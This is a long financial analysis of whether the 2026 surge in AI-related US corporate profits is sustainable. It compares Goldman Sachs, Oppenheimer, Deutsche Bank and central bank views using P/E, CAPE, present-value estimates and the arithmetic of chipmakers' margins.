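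Goldman estimated the possible size of that surprise in the summer. Analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 22% in 2027, but the bank argued that growth of roughly 45% was possible, because the build-outs of railways and cars had added investment worth 2–3% of GDP. From a base of about $755 billion, that would mean spending nearly $1.1 trillion instead of $920 billion. In the buyers-and-sellers example, spending had to grow by about 35% a year to keep combined profit above zero without any AI revenue, so growth of 45% would be enough and 22% would not. The comparison with railways suggests how big an investment boom can get, but it gives no reason to expect spending to stay at that level. A higher peak would also leave the hyperscalers with more depreciation to charge afterwards.

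Snider's own profit forecasts were also too low. In December 2025 he predicted 12% growth for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman’s Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025), and he kept that forecast in April. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs has a bullish message on the S&P 500* gives the April forecasts in dollars. The 2026 EPS in the table's last row comes from applying Goldman's 36% growth to 2025 EPS of $275.

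| Goldman's forecast in | 2026 EPS | Growth in 2026 | 2027 EPS | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $309 | 12% | $342 | about 10% |
| May 2026 | $340 | 24% | $385 | 13% |
| Autumn 2026 | about $374 | 36% | $415 | 11% |

Between April and the autumn, Goldman raised its forecasts of earnings per share (EPS) for both 2026 and 2027 by 21%, adding $65 and $73 respectively. It had therefore treated all of the year's surprise as lasting. If a third of the extra $65 had come from temporary shortages and rush orders, and Goldman had kept the rest of its forecast unchanged, EPS in 2027 would have been about $391, only 5% above 2026. The 11% growth forecast for 2027 starts from a much higher level, so it is less cautious than it looks beside the 36% for 2026.

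The upgrades were broad but uneven. Zhao reports that by June analysts had raised more forecasts than they had cut in every sector. Expected earnings were up 30% for AI infrastructure companies, compared with 15% for the index. In April Goldman attributed about 40% of the year's profit growth to AI investment, and by May it attributed about half.

Analysts' three years of low capex forecasts are decent evidence about the next quarter or two, but very weak evidence about when the upswing will end. Forecasters who adjust slowly will guess too low in any long upswing. If an industry's profits grow by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive years and then fall by 20%, a forecaster who always expects last year's growth to continue will be ten points too low in the second and third years and fifty points too high in the fourth, so his record will look most reassuring just before his largest error. The three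 years of low capex forecasts also all come from a single boom, so they don't amount to three independent tests.

Snider partly accepts this. He warned in May that recent increases in forecasts had set a high bar for further ones. His own error also shows how uncertain profit growth is. He underestimated growth in 2026 by 24 percentage points, and an equal overestimate for 2027 would mean profits fall 13% instead of growing 11%.

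### Are investors sceptical or euphoric?

Some investors worried in the summer that AI shares were suspiciously cheap, since a low P/E suggests doubt about the profits. Snider replied in the July interview that investors treat both high and low valuations as warnings. He said he takes comfort in bearish arguments because they are a sign that investors still demand some reward for risk, and that shares would clearly be too expensive if everyone agreed the outlook was bright.

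The argument that low P/Es show investors are already sceptical is a good answer to anyone who would call a bubble regardless of price. It works less well against Oppenheimer because a low P/E on a cyclical company can itself be a sign of peak profits (the Molodovsky effect). The important question is how much of a decline the price already allows for. If investors had paid only 15 times Firm B's peak EPS of 30, its shares would have cost 450. When EPS dropped to 12 and the P/E returned to 20, they would still have lost 47%, compared with 60% for those who paid 20 times earnings.

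Snider's main evidence that investors were sceptical was that P/Es on most chip shares, including memory makers, had barely risen. That evidence is ambiguous, because a steady P/E can also mean that investors expected the extra profit to last. By early June a basket of chipmakers, power-equipment firms and other AI suppliers had gained 33% while forecasts of its earnings had risen 30%, which suggests that they did. The evidence of scepticism became stronger later in the summer, when Oppenheimer's team found that P/Es had dropped for hardware and chip shares. The hyperscalers were a better example even in July, when Snider said their P/Es were at their lowest in ten years, similar to those of March 2020.

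Goldman also tried to measure excitement directly in a note of 5 June, in which Snider's team ranked nine indicators of share prices, trading, and investor and corporate sentiment against their history since 1995 and took the median ranking. Awesome Capital's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), which reposts a news account of the note, puts the median at the 86th percentile, meaning that the typical indicator had been lower 86% of the time. The median had reached the 100th percentile in the dot-com bubble and the 95th at the 2021 market peak.

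The gauge's components gave mixed signals. Trading in companies worth more than ten times their yearly sales had been heavier only in 2000. But bets against the median S&P 500 company equalled 3.2% of its market value, the most outside the 2008 financial crisis. About 100 companies were on course to list their shares in 2026, compared with nearly 400 in 1999. In a survey of individual investors, 37% were bearish and 36% bullish. Such surveys can change quickly, and by 25 June the bullish share had risen to 44.9%, according to a market commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026).

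The choice of indicators matters too. Weeks earlier, another Goldman measure, its Risk Appetite Indicator, had risen to the 99th percentile of its readings since 1991, the Miami Herald reported. A median of nine indicators also hides extremes, because four could be at record highs without changing it.

A more basic limitation is that the gauge measures speculative excess in share prices, trading and new issues, but not how long companies can sustain their current profits. A reading below those of 2000 and 2021 therefore supports what Oppenheimer had already conceded, that this is not a repeat of the dot-com valuation bubble, but it has little bearing on the rest of his warning.

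Snider qualified the gauge by writing that the market could fall without first reaching extreme exuberance, Zhao reports in *本轮美股牛市与历史泡沫顶峰相比还差多远？*. The same study listed four conditions that had accompanied the end of earlier expensive, concentrated bull markets: speculative mania, a worsening outlook for growth, very heavy share issuance and tighter policy from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. None was fully in place in June, though each was closer than at the start of the year. Goldman's economists thought then that interest-rate rises were unlikely, but the Federal Reserve had raised rates by the time Snider dismissed the earnings bubble in September.

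### Support from Deutsche Bank

Binky Chadha, who leads Deutsche Bank's equity strategy team, reached a similar view separately. 东方财富网's *不认同美股“崩盘论”！高盛和德银一致看多* (2026) reports that in September his team expected third-quarter profits to be about 30% higher than a year earlier and raised its 2027 earnings forecast to $420 a share. That is within $5 of Goldman's forecast. Deutsche's growth rate for 2027 is higher, at nearly 17% against Goldman's 11%, largely because its forecast implies lower EPS in 2026, about $360 against Goldman's $374.

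Chadha also pointed out that US shares had risen in the last quarter of 21 of the past 23 years with midterm elections. That pattern may help investors decide whether to hold shares until the end of the year, but it isn't evidence that chipmakers can keep their profits. The banks' agreement on 2027 is stronger evidence, though weaker than two independent findings would be, because both forecasts rely on the same companies' results and spending plans. Another optimist, the well-known Wall Street strategist Ed Yardeni, cut his year-end target for the S&P 500 that month from 8,400 to 7,900, having raised it only in August.

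### Where Snider and Oppenheimer disagree

Snider and Oppenheimer disagree partly about what "earnings bubble" means. Snider takes it to mean that profits are about to collapse, and he denies that they are. Oppenheimer was asking whether technology profits can last. If profits are too high to last but come down slowly, Snider would say there had been no bubble, and Oppenheimer could say there had been one.

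They are also talking about different companies. Snider forecasts profits for the whole S&P 500, while the August warning concerned technology. Suppose AI suppliers earn a fifth of the index's profits and those profits fall by 30%. That would cut index profits by 6%, which 7.5% growth at all the other companies would offset. Shareholders in the suppliers would have been hurt by an earnings bubble even though index profits were flat. Snider expects index profits to grow by 11%, not stay flat, but that forecast could still be right if the suppliers' profits fell less sharply and other companies did well.

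The time horizons barely overlap either. Snider's published forecasts end in 2028. In June 2026 Wilson and Chang were worried about profits "beyond" the next two or three years, a period that begins roughly when his forecasts end. Good results in 2027 would therefore support Snider but do little to address Wilson and Chang's concern.

Goldman's US forecast and Oppenheimer's warning differ over whether the 2026 level of profits will last. The forecast has earnings growing from about $374 a share that year, while the warning implies that some of technology's contribution to that figure is temporary. Snider has taken the greater risk of being wrong, since EPS below $374 in either 2027 or 2028 would refute his forecast of continued growth. No comparable result could refute Oppenheimer's warning, because it says only that AI may be producing an earnings bubble.

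Investors might not gain even if the profit forecast is correct. In September 2025, Ryan Hammond and his colleagues at Goldman estimated that a major slowdown in AI investment could cut the S&P 500's P/E by up to 20%, according to Fortune. A decline half that size would cancel a full year of the profit growth Snider expects.

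## The case that share prices are too high as well

Snider and Oppenheimer disagree about profits, but neither thinks that share prices have risen far more than profits. By autumn, the figures seemed to support them more strongly than in the summer. On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 traded at 17.7 times forward earnings, its lowest level in three years and below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026). Since January, profit forecasts had risen 34% and prices only 7%. After a week of heavy selling, Yardeni (2026) still saw an "earnings-led bull market" in *US MARKETS CALL*.

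Critics answer that a low forward P/E proves little when the profit forecast used to calculate it is in dispute. US shares look expensive when they compare prices with measures that depend less on next year's profits, such as the past decade's profits or the total income that AI could plausibly bring to shareholders.

### Dividing by ten years of profits

The best-known alternative is the cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, which the economist Robert Shiller popularised. It is today's share price divided by average EPS over the past ten years, with each year's figure restated in today's dollars to remove inflation:

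$$\text{CAPE} = \frac{P}{\frac{1}{10}\left(E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_{10}\right)}$$

Here $P$ is the price and $E_1$ to $E_{10}$ are the ten inflation-adjusted yearly earnings figures. A decade usually includes both good and bad years, so one exceptional year has a limited effect.

Suppose a company has earned 10 a share in each of the past ten years, after inflation, and its shares cost 200. Its forward P/E and its CAPE are both 20. Analysts then forecast a profit of 15 a share for next year. If the price doesn't move, the forward P/E drops by a third, to 13.3, while CAPE stays at 20 because it includes no forecasts. Once the company has earned the 15, its ten-year average rises to 10.5 and its CAPE falls by 5%, to 19.

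When the share price rises along with profit, P/E and CAPE can give opposite impressions. Firm B, from the first table, had an ordinary P/E of 20 at its peak price of 600. But if it had earned 10 a share in each of the previous nine years, its ten-year average profit was (9 × 10 + 30) / 10, or 12 a share, and its CAPE was 50. The high CAPE was a correct warning, because profit later fell to 12. If profit had stayed at 30, it would have been a false alarm, and at the same price CAPE would have taken another nine years to fall to 20.

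The S&P 500's CAPE was 40.3 on data to 9 September, according to Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026), a post for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. That was the highest since late 1999, when it reached 44.2, and well above its ten-year average of 32.6. In early November, after share prices had fallen, it was still near 39, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article on an AI-assisted news site. On 20 November, the economist Menzie Chinn posted charts in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) that showed forward P/Es far down and CAPE still very high. A reader, Steven Kopits, replied that this implies one of the two measures is wrong.

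Both ratios use the same price, so dividing one by the other compares expected profits with past profits. In early November the result was 39 / 17.7, or about 2.2, which means analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn more than twice as much over the next year as they had earned in an average year of the past decade, after inflation. If profits had grown at a steady 4% a year after inflation, the figure would be about 1.2. Some of the difference arises because Shiller's earnings include write-offs that analysts usually leave out of their forecasts, but most of it comes from the recent surge in profits.

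However, CAPE is a poor guide to timing. Leger finds that it has little power to predict returns over the next one to five years and is more useful over longer periods. Using a model, Leger estimates that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years, which would turn $100 into $123. CAPE is now more than twice its long-run average, and US shares have looked expensive on this measure for the whole of the past decade. Investors who avoided them for that reason missed very large gains.

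A P/E of 17.7 means companies are expected to earn 5.6% of their share price over the next year. The Culled Criterion gives a yield of 4.86% on ten-year US government bonds, so shareholders were getting less than one percentage point extra for taking much more risk. If profits came in 20% below forecast, they would amount to 4.5% of the share price, less than the bond pays. The comparison is somewhat unfair to shares, because profits tend to grow over time while a bond's payments are fixed, but it explains how shares can be cheaper than their ten-year average without being a bargain.

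### How much AI could be worth to shareholders

Wilson and Chang, the Goldman researchers who wrote about an "earnings bubble" in June 2026, had already tried to judge share prices without using a P/E. In November 2025 they compared the rise in the value of AI companies with the extra income AI might bring to the owners of US businesses as a group. Companies together can't earn more than the economy can provide, even though one company can grow by taking customers from another.

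The estimate starts from productivity. AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would eventually make GDP and company earnings roughly 15% higher, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*. Workers would receive part of the extra output as wages. The rest is capital income, which goes to the owners of businesses. Since most of it would arrive years from now, the researchers discounted it to a present value:

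$$\text{present value} = \sum_t \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $C_t$ is the extra capital income in year $t$ and $r$ is again the required return. Their baseline was $8 trillion. The plausible range ran from $5 trillion to $19 trillion, depending, as investingLive (2025) explains, on how fast companies adopt AI and how much more productive it makes them.

By then AI-related companies had gained more than $19 trillion in value since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as much as the top of that range. Chip companies and private AI developers alone had gained more than the $8 trillion baseline, and their gains are hard to attribute to anything other than AI.

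In the June update, which Goldman Sachs confirms is also by Wilson and Chang, the gap was wider.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in value of AI-related companies since November 2022 | $19 trillion | $27 trillion |
| Baseline present value of extra US capital income from AI | $8 trillion | $9 trillion |
| Rise in value divided by baseline | 2.4 | 3.0 |

In seven months the market value of these companies had risen by about $8 trillion, while Goldman had raised its estimate of what AI would earn by about $1 trillion.

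The $27 trillion overstates what investors are paying for AI because, as Wilson and Chang point out, the hyperscalers have large businesses that owe little to AI. Zhao reports a gain of about $14 trillion for the companies most purely involved in AI, or about $17 trillion if a quarter of the other companies' gains is included. The starting date also raises all three figures, because US shares had hit a low only weeks before ChatGPT appeared and would probably have recovered somewhat without it. Even so, the smallest figure is more than one and a half times the baseline.

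The November study found that the expected benefits of AI were large enough to justify the planned capex. But an investment that is good for the economy can still be a bad purchase for shareholders who pay too much for their part of it. Wilson and Chang thought this had happened in the 1920s and the 1990s, even though the innovations of those decades were real.

They described two ways investors might overpay. In the "fallacy of aggregation", investors value each company as if it will be the winner. If a customer spends $100 on AI, the chip designer, the cloud provider and the model developer can't each make a profit of $60 from it, but investors might price their shares as if they will. In the "fallacy of extrapolation", investors assume that an early burst of profit will continue, although competition usually reduces it.

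Optimists can close the gap between market value and baseline by changing the assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect on the present value |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt AI faster | The income arrives sooner, so discounting reduces it less |
| AI raises productivity more | There is more extra output to divide |
| Owners of capital receive a larger share of the gains | Less of the extra output goes to wages |
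| US companies earn more of the world's AI income | Income from abroad adds to the US total |
| Investors accept a lower return | Income in later years is worth more today |

The baseline has to triple to match $27 trillion. These effects roughly multiply, so three changes that each add 44% would be enough. Matching the narrower $14 trillion would take two changes of 25% each, which is not far-fetched. The wider figure needs several favorable changes at once. In Zhao's optimistic case, US companies take half of the world's AI income, capital receives well above its usual share, adoption is faster and the required return is lower. A lower required return is harder to accept if Oppenheimer is right that the cost of capital has risen since the pandemic.

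Wilson and Chang think the most credible of the optimistic stories is that AI companies will take a larger share of profits, because those companies already earn unusually high profits. But some of those profits come from the investment boom itself. What a hyperscaler pays for chips in 2026 is weak evidence of what its own customers will pay for AI in 2035, and the present value depends on those customers' payments.

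The study therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about valuation and earnings. Three times the baseline looks like a valuation bubble, but forward P/Es had not risen in 2026. The $27 trillion is too high only if AI companies' profits prove less durable than investors assume, so the researchers warned of an earnings bubble.

### Four warning signs from the late 1990s

In the same work, Wilson and Chang looked for four developments in the wider economy that had accompanied the dot-com boom. One is a growing current account deficit, which means, roughly, that a country's payments abroad exceed its income from abroad by a widening margin.

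| Sign | Late 1990s | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually high investment | A long technology boom across the economy | A larger share of GDP than at the 1990s peak, but a shorter and narrower boom |
| Falling profit margins | Margins fell after 1997 as wages rose | Profits near their record share of GDP |
| More borrowing by companies | Financing needs and debt rose sharply | Hyperscalers had much less cash left after capex, but companies as a whole could still cover their investment |
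| Growing current account deficit | It widened | It was shrinking |

In late 2025 the researchers had found these signs largely absent. Since then only investment had changed much, after the largest cloud companies raised their spending plans for 2026 by nearly 50% in about six months.

Wilson and Chang call the comparison "more reassuring than not" but warn against relying on it too heavily. One reason for caution is that two of the missing signs depend on profits. If a burst of capex temporarily raises profits, it also keeps margins high and reduces companies' need to borrow, so both measures would look healthy during an earnings bubble. The shrinking current account deficit is more independent evidence. Optimists can also take some comfort from the history, since margins began to fall about three years before share prices peaked in 2000, and this time they had not begun to fall as of June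 2026.

Outside AI, the American economy was much weaker than in the 1990s. Zhao reports that households' income after tax and inflation had grown by about 1% a year over the previous two years, compared with 5–6% in the late 1990s. Because the economy had not overheated, it had less to correct, but its weakness also left it less able to make up for a fall in AI investment.

### Owen Lamont's arithmetic

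Goldman sells investment services, but people outside the banks also argue that share prices are too high. Owen Lamont of Acadian, who had drawn attention to the forecast of 20.2% yearly earnings growth, also checked how accurate such forecasts had been. Since 1985 analysts had predicted average growth of about 13% a year, and companies had achieved about 7% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999*). Citing research by the economist Pedro Bordalo and three colleagues, Lamont argues that when profits are growing fast, investors expect the growth to continue and become too optimistic.

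If companies again achieve the same fraction of the forecast, profits will grow by about 10.9% a year instead of 20.2%. After five years they would be 1.7 times their starting level instead of 2.5 times, a shortfall of a third. Growth of 10.9% is almost exactly what Snider's team forecasts for 2027 and 2028, so someone could accept Goldman's optimistic view of profits and still expect shareholders to be disappointed.

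Lamont's argument is about analysts' forecasts, though, and investors may have set prices on a more modest view of growth. Analysts had also just been too cautious about 2026, so their long record of excessive optimism is a weak guide to any single year.

Haver Analytics, a supplier of economic data, carries a broader argument on its website. The amount investors pay for each dollar of a company's sales depends on both its P/E and its profit margin:

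$$\frac{\text{price}}{\text{sales}} = \text{P/E} \times \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{sales}}$$

At a P/E of 20 and a margin of 8%, investors pay $1.60 for a dollar of sales. If the margin rises to 12% and the P/E stays at 20, they pay $2.40, a 50% increase that the P/E does not reflect. The Haver commentary says that high multiples on top of historically wide margins have made share values "unprecedentedly huge in proportion to corporate operations", and that only an "AI-driven golden age" could justify them. By November 2026 the forward multiple was no longer high by the standards of the past decade, so this argument depends mainly on the margins.

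### What the central banks concluded

The Bank of England has been making a similar point for more than a year. In October 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, singled out backward-looking measures of US shares, including CAPE, as a place to look for excessive valuations, Fortune (2025) reported. *All chips in!*, an article by Bank staff from the same period, found that AI shares were the main reason CAPE was close to its dot-com peak. It added that such measures don't fully account for the fast profit growth analysts expect from AI companies.

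In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings news but found that valuations had "become more stretched" on some metrics. AI shares had fallen by the time the Bank published the next edition on 26 November. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), the Bank still thought valuations were too high on some measures ("stretched", as Reuters quotes it) and depended heavily on technology companies delivering the AI profits that investors expected. The November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also describes "repeated swings" in investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings and raises concerns about how companies are paying for the AI build-out.

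The European Central Bank reached much the same view that month. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related companies.

Central banks don't sell shares, so they lack the incentive that discourages bank analysts from predicting bubbles. They have an incentive to warn of them, since people are more likely to blame a regulator for missing a crash than for giving an unnecessary warning. Neither central bank predicted a crash. Their wording also doesn't settle whether the problem is prices or profits, because "stretched on some measures" and "dependent on ambitious earnings" can describe the same shares.

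### Are profit margins permanently higher?

Before he wrote about an earnings bubble, Oppenheimer made a ten-year forecast for world shares, in which Goldman Sachs quotes him as calling CAPE "a useful but incomplete predictor". CAPE alone implied returns of less than 5% a year, but he expected 7.7%. He argued that "structurally higher margins" and better returns on shareholders' capital partly justified high valuations. Companies had become more efficient, and more profitable kinds of business made up a larger part of the stock market.

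The argument is good if the change is permanent. Suppose a company has steady sales of 100 a year, and its profit was 8 a year for nine years and 12 in the tenth. If its shares are worth 240 in total, its CAPE is nearly 29, because nine of the ten years in the average had the lower profit. If the company can keep earning 12, investors are paying 20 times its real earning power, and CAPE makes the shares look more expensive than they are. If its margin goes back to 8%, they are paying 30 times, and CAPE was about right.

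Some evidence points to a lasting change. Wilson and Chang write that profits have been taking a larger share of the US economy for some time, so the AI boom can't be the whole explanation. But a rise in margins more than ten years ago is already reflected in the ten years of earnings that CAPE averages, so it can't explain why CAPE is high now. Oppenheimer's reply therefore depends on improvements made within the past decade, and profits' share of the economy has risen sharply again during the AI boom. He would have to assume that much of this recent increase will last, but in August he doubted that it would for technology companies.

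His two positions are partly compatible. The forecast covered shares worldwide, including banks, drug companies and carmakers, and he said only that higher margins partly justified their prices. He also expected valuations to fall slightly over the decade, with earnings growing about 10% more than prices. But someone who suspects that today's margins are a bubble can't use them to show that shares in the technology companies most dependent on AI spending are reasonably priced.

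The disagreement is thus largely about which profits to divide the share price by. The Economist's *The stock market has become impossible to value* (2026) reported in early December that soaring earnings were confounding the usual valuation measures. The next table sets the S&P 500's forward profit at 100 and holds the price at its early November level.

| Profit used to value the index | Amount | Price divided by that profit |
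|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast for the next twelve months | 100 | 17.7 |
| 20% below the forecast | 80 | 22.1 |
| 40% below the forecast | 60 | 29.5 |
| Average of the past ten years, after inflation | about 45 | about 39 |

Someone who uses the first row sees an ordinary price and, if he doubts the profit, calls it an earnings bubble, while someone who uses the last row can call the same shares a valuation bubble on the same day. The last row is probably too pessimistic because it leaves out a decade of real growth, and the first makes no allowance for disappointment.

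If profits turned out 23% below the forecast, investors in November 2026 would have paid 23 times earnings. Oppenheimer had called valuations "increasingly stretched" at that same multiple a year before.

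## How much profit depends on rising AI spending and high chip margins

Investors in November 2026 were paying either 17.7 or 23 times earnings, depending on how much of the forecast profit companies actually earn. Analysts expect much of that profit to come from companies that sell chips, memory and other data-centre equipment. Ben Snider's team at Goldman considered how long those companies can sustain those profits in a December note, *Debating earnings in 2028... and beyond*. 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026) describes the note.

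The team wrote that capital spending on AI still accounts for about half of the growth in S&P 500 profits. Most of the investors it had spoken to were confident that planned data centres would sustain spending and profits through 2027. They were less sure about 2028, because they doubted that companies could keep investing so heavily or that chipmakers could maintain their margins as competition and supply grew.

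Analysts expect profits at the companies that benefit from AI capex to keep growing, but more slowly each year. The consensus figures in the note are 106% growth in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 26% in 2028. For the whole index, Goldman forecasts EPS of $460 in 2028, below the consensus of $499. Both forecasts assume that the boost from AI capex fades gradually.

### What changed between September and December

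Goldman's growth rates look very different from those it gave in the autumn, but its profit forecasts for 2027 and 2028 have hardly changed. The table's December EPS figures for 2026 and 2027 are calculated backwards from $460.

| | Autumn 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPS growth in 2026 | 36% | about 30% |
| EPS growth in 2027 | 11% | 18% |
| EPS growth in 2028 | 11% | 11% |
| 2026 EPS | about $374 | about $351 |
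| 2027 EPS | $415 | about $415 |
| 2028 EPS | $460 | $460 |

Only the starting point differs, probably because big technology companies have booked gains on their stakes in other firms. The December growth rates exclude these gains. The 36% probably includes them, although EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that it does not. Second-quarter EPS grew by 51% with the gains. Without them, it grew by 31%, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), an Investing.com article. A 20-point gap in one quarter adds about 5 points to growth for the year, which is most of the difference between 30% and 36%.

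On the lower base, growth slows from 30% to 18% and then to 11%, a more gradual slowdown than the autumn figures suggested. Snider's forecast of continued growth would be wrong if EPS fell below about $351, rather than $374. Since April, Goldman has raised its 2026 forecast by about 14% and its 2027 forecast by 21%, so it expects this year's surprise to last and grow.

The lower base also resolves the conflict over the consensus. If EPS starts at $275 in 2025 and grows by 30%, 19% and 17%, it reaches $498 in 2028, close to the consensus of $499. The 19% and 17% that International Business Times attributed to Snider's team were therefore very probably the consensus growth rates for 2027 and 2028. Goldman's 2027 forecast is only about 2% below the consensus, so nearly all of its disagreement with other analysts is about 2028.

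Goldman's forecast of $460 is only mildly more cautious than analysts' $499. Goldman finds that over the past 35 years, profits have often come in 5–10% below what analysts expected two years earlier. A shortfall of that size would put profits between $449 and $474, and Goldman's forecast is near the middle of that range. It therefore corrects for analysts' typical optimism but makes almost no allowance for an unusual boom ending badly.

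The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. Analysts kept expecting one too early. Snider likewise told clients in January 2026 that growth in AI capex would start to slow that year, Fortune (2026) reported.

### How large the sellers' profits have become

AI infrastructure companies supply half of the growth in index profits but a much smaller share of the profits themselves. That share can be estimated from the figures in the December note. If index profits grow by 30% in 2026 and these companies supply half of the growth, they add profit equal to 15% of the 2025 index total. To add that much by growing 106%, they must have earned about 14% of the 2025 total. The next table extends this calculation using the consensus growth rates.

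| Year | S&P 500 profit (2025 = 100) | AI infrastructure companies | Their share | All other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 86 |
| 2026 | 130 | 29 | 22% | 101 |
| 2027 | 155 | 45 | 29% | 110 |
| 2028 | 181 | 57 | 31% | 124 |

The estimate is rough, since "about half" could mean 45% or 55%, but it gives a sense of scale. The sellers add about 15 or 16 in profit in both 2026 and 2027, and another 12 in 2028. Analysts describe the boost as fading because profit growth slows from 106% to 54%, but the increases are large in all three years.

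Based on the table's figures, if the sellers' profits in 2027 returned to their 2025 level and every other company met its forecast, index profits would be 20% below the consensus. Investors buying at the early November share price would then have paid about 22 times earnings. If the sellers made no profit, the shortfall would be 29%, so a shortfall of 40% would also require another problem, such as a recession or a collapse in the hyperscalers' own profits.

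The 2028 consensus also depends on profit growth outside AI. In the table, profits at all other companies grow by about 9% in 2027 and 13% in 2028. These rates are imprecise because the profits are what remains after subtracting other rounded numbers, but they fit Goldman's view that the consensus is too high for companies outside AI infrastructure. Some of the gap between $460 and $499 therefore has nothing to do with chips.

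Ten companies account for 68% of the profit growth that analysts expect in 2027 and 59% in 2028. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, accounts for 21% of the growth expected in 2028. Broadcom, another chip designer, accounts for 9%, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon account for 6% each. If Nvidia's profit did not grow in 2028, the index's profit growth would drop from 17% to about 13%. If Broadcom's profit did not grow either, it would drop to about 12%, close to Goldman's forecast.

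MarketWatch's *This is the biggest threat to the AI-powered bull market* (2026) reports even greater concentration, with five companies supplying 68% of profit growth in 2027: Nvidia, Broadcom, the memory makers Micron and Sandisk, and the drug company Merck. This count is inconsistent with Goldman's if both use the same forecasts, because the next five companies would have to add nothing. The two counts probably use different definitions of profit or forecasts from different dates. Either way, an investor who buys the whole index for safety is relying on a handful of chip companies for most of its profit growth.

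John Higgins of Capital Economics, who had worried about AI profits in March, told MarketWatch that he expected the surge in earnings to partly reverse in 2027. He doubted that workers would accept an even smaller share of national income, or that American AI companies could earn as much in markets such as China as older US companies have. His forecast is bolder than Oppenheimer's warning because strong earnings in 2027 would prove it wrong.

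### Why the growth of spending matters more than its level

The usual measure of the AI boom is the hyperscalers' capex, but this includes some spending unrelated to AI and omits AI spending by many other companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) explains how Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, tried to correct for both in August. He started with the hyperscalers' expected capex of $794 billion and subtracted what they had spent in 2022, because he attributed nearly all of the increase since then to AI. He then added spending by private companies, other listed US companies and firms abroad, leaving out leased equipment that another company might already have counted.

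The result was about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the US. Two cross-checks, one from suppliers' profits and one from official investment and trade data, gave nearly the same totals. By mid-November, Goldman was forecasting $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027, EconoTimes reports.

A seller's revenue each year is roughly what its customers spend on its products that year, so

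$$\text{sellers' profit} = \text{spending} \times \text{margin}$$

If the margin doesn't change, the sellers' profit grows only when spending grows, not when spending merely stays high. The next table uses Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2027, invented figures for 2028 and 2029, and a 60% margin throughout.

| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | Growth in spending | Sellers' profit ($ trillion) | Growth in profit |
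|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 | | 0.66 | |
| 2027 | 1.8 | 64% | 1.08 | 64% |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 11% | 1.20 | 11% |
| 2029 | 2.0 | 0% | 1.20 | 0% |

If customers spent nearly twice as much in 2029 as in 2026 but the sellers' profits didn't grow, an investor who had paid for 26% growth would be badly disappointed, even though nobody had cancelled a data centre.

A lower margin can reduce profit even if spending is still growing slowly. Suppose spending rises 11% in 2028, from 1.8 to 2.0, as in the table, but the margin drops from 60% to 50%. Profit would fall 7%, from 1.08 to 1.00. It would fall at any margin below 54%. Most suppliers earn well under 60%, but any seller whose margin shrinks by a sixth while its sales grow by 11% loses 7% of its profit.

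Goldman expects the year-over-year rise in AI investment as a share of GDP to peak in the first half of 2027. After that, the sellers' sales could keep growing, but probably by less each year.

Profit growth of 26% in 2028 is hard to explain. At unchanged margins, spending would have to rise from $1.8 trillion to nearly $2.3 trillion. In August, Briggs projected that global AI investment would rise from 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 to 1.4% in 2028. If nominal world GDP grows by 5%, spending would increase by about 13%. His US projection, a rise from 2.5% to 2.8% of GDP, implies an increase of about 18%. To reach 26%, the sellers would need wider margins or a larger share of the spending, but Snider assumes that chip margins will fall slightly that year.

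Briggs's path may be too low. It implied spending of about $1.5 trillion in 2027, and within three months Goldman had raised its estimate to $1.8 trillion. Briggs also tracked early indicators, such as the price of renting AI chips and imports of chipmaking machines into Taiwan and South Korea. In August, all of them were near their highest levels since 2022. These indicators are good evidence about the next few quarters, but they can't establish what will happen in 2028.

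The wider economy depends much less on AI spending than the companies selling the equipment do. Goldman expects annualised US spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion a year later, nearly 4% of the economy, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). These are year-end rates, so they are higher than the totals for each year. Goldman thinks this spending adds only 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027, or 0.2 points without investment in semiconductors. The contribution is small because most of the equipment is imported, and GDP excludes imports. Investors who watch for a recession might therefore get no warning of a fall in chipmakers' profits.

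### Chip margins and the price of memory

Nvidia announced on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales, though net income can also include gains on stakes in other companies. If that margin fell to 45%, which is still higher than most manufacturers earn, the same revenue would produce $52 billion, or 20% less. Nvidia would then need 25% more revenue to earn the same profit as before.

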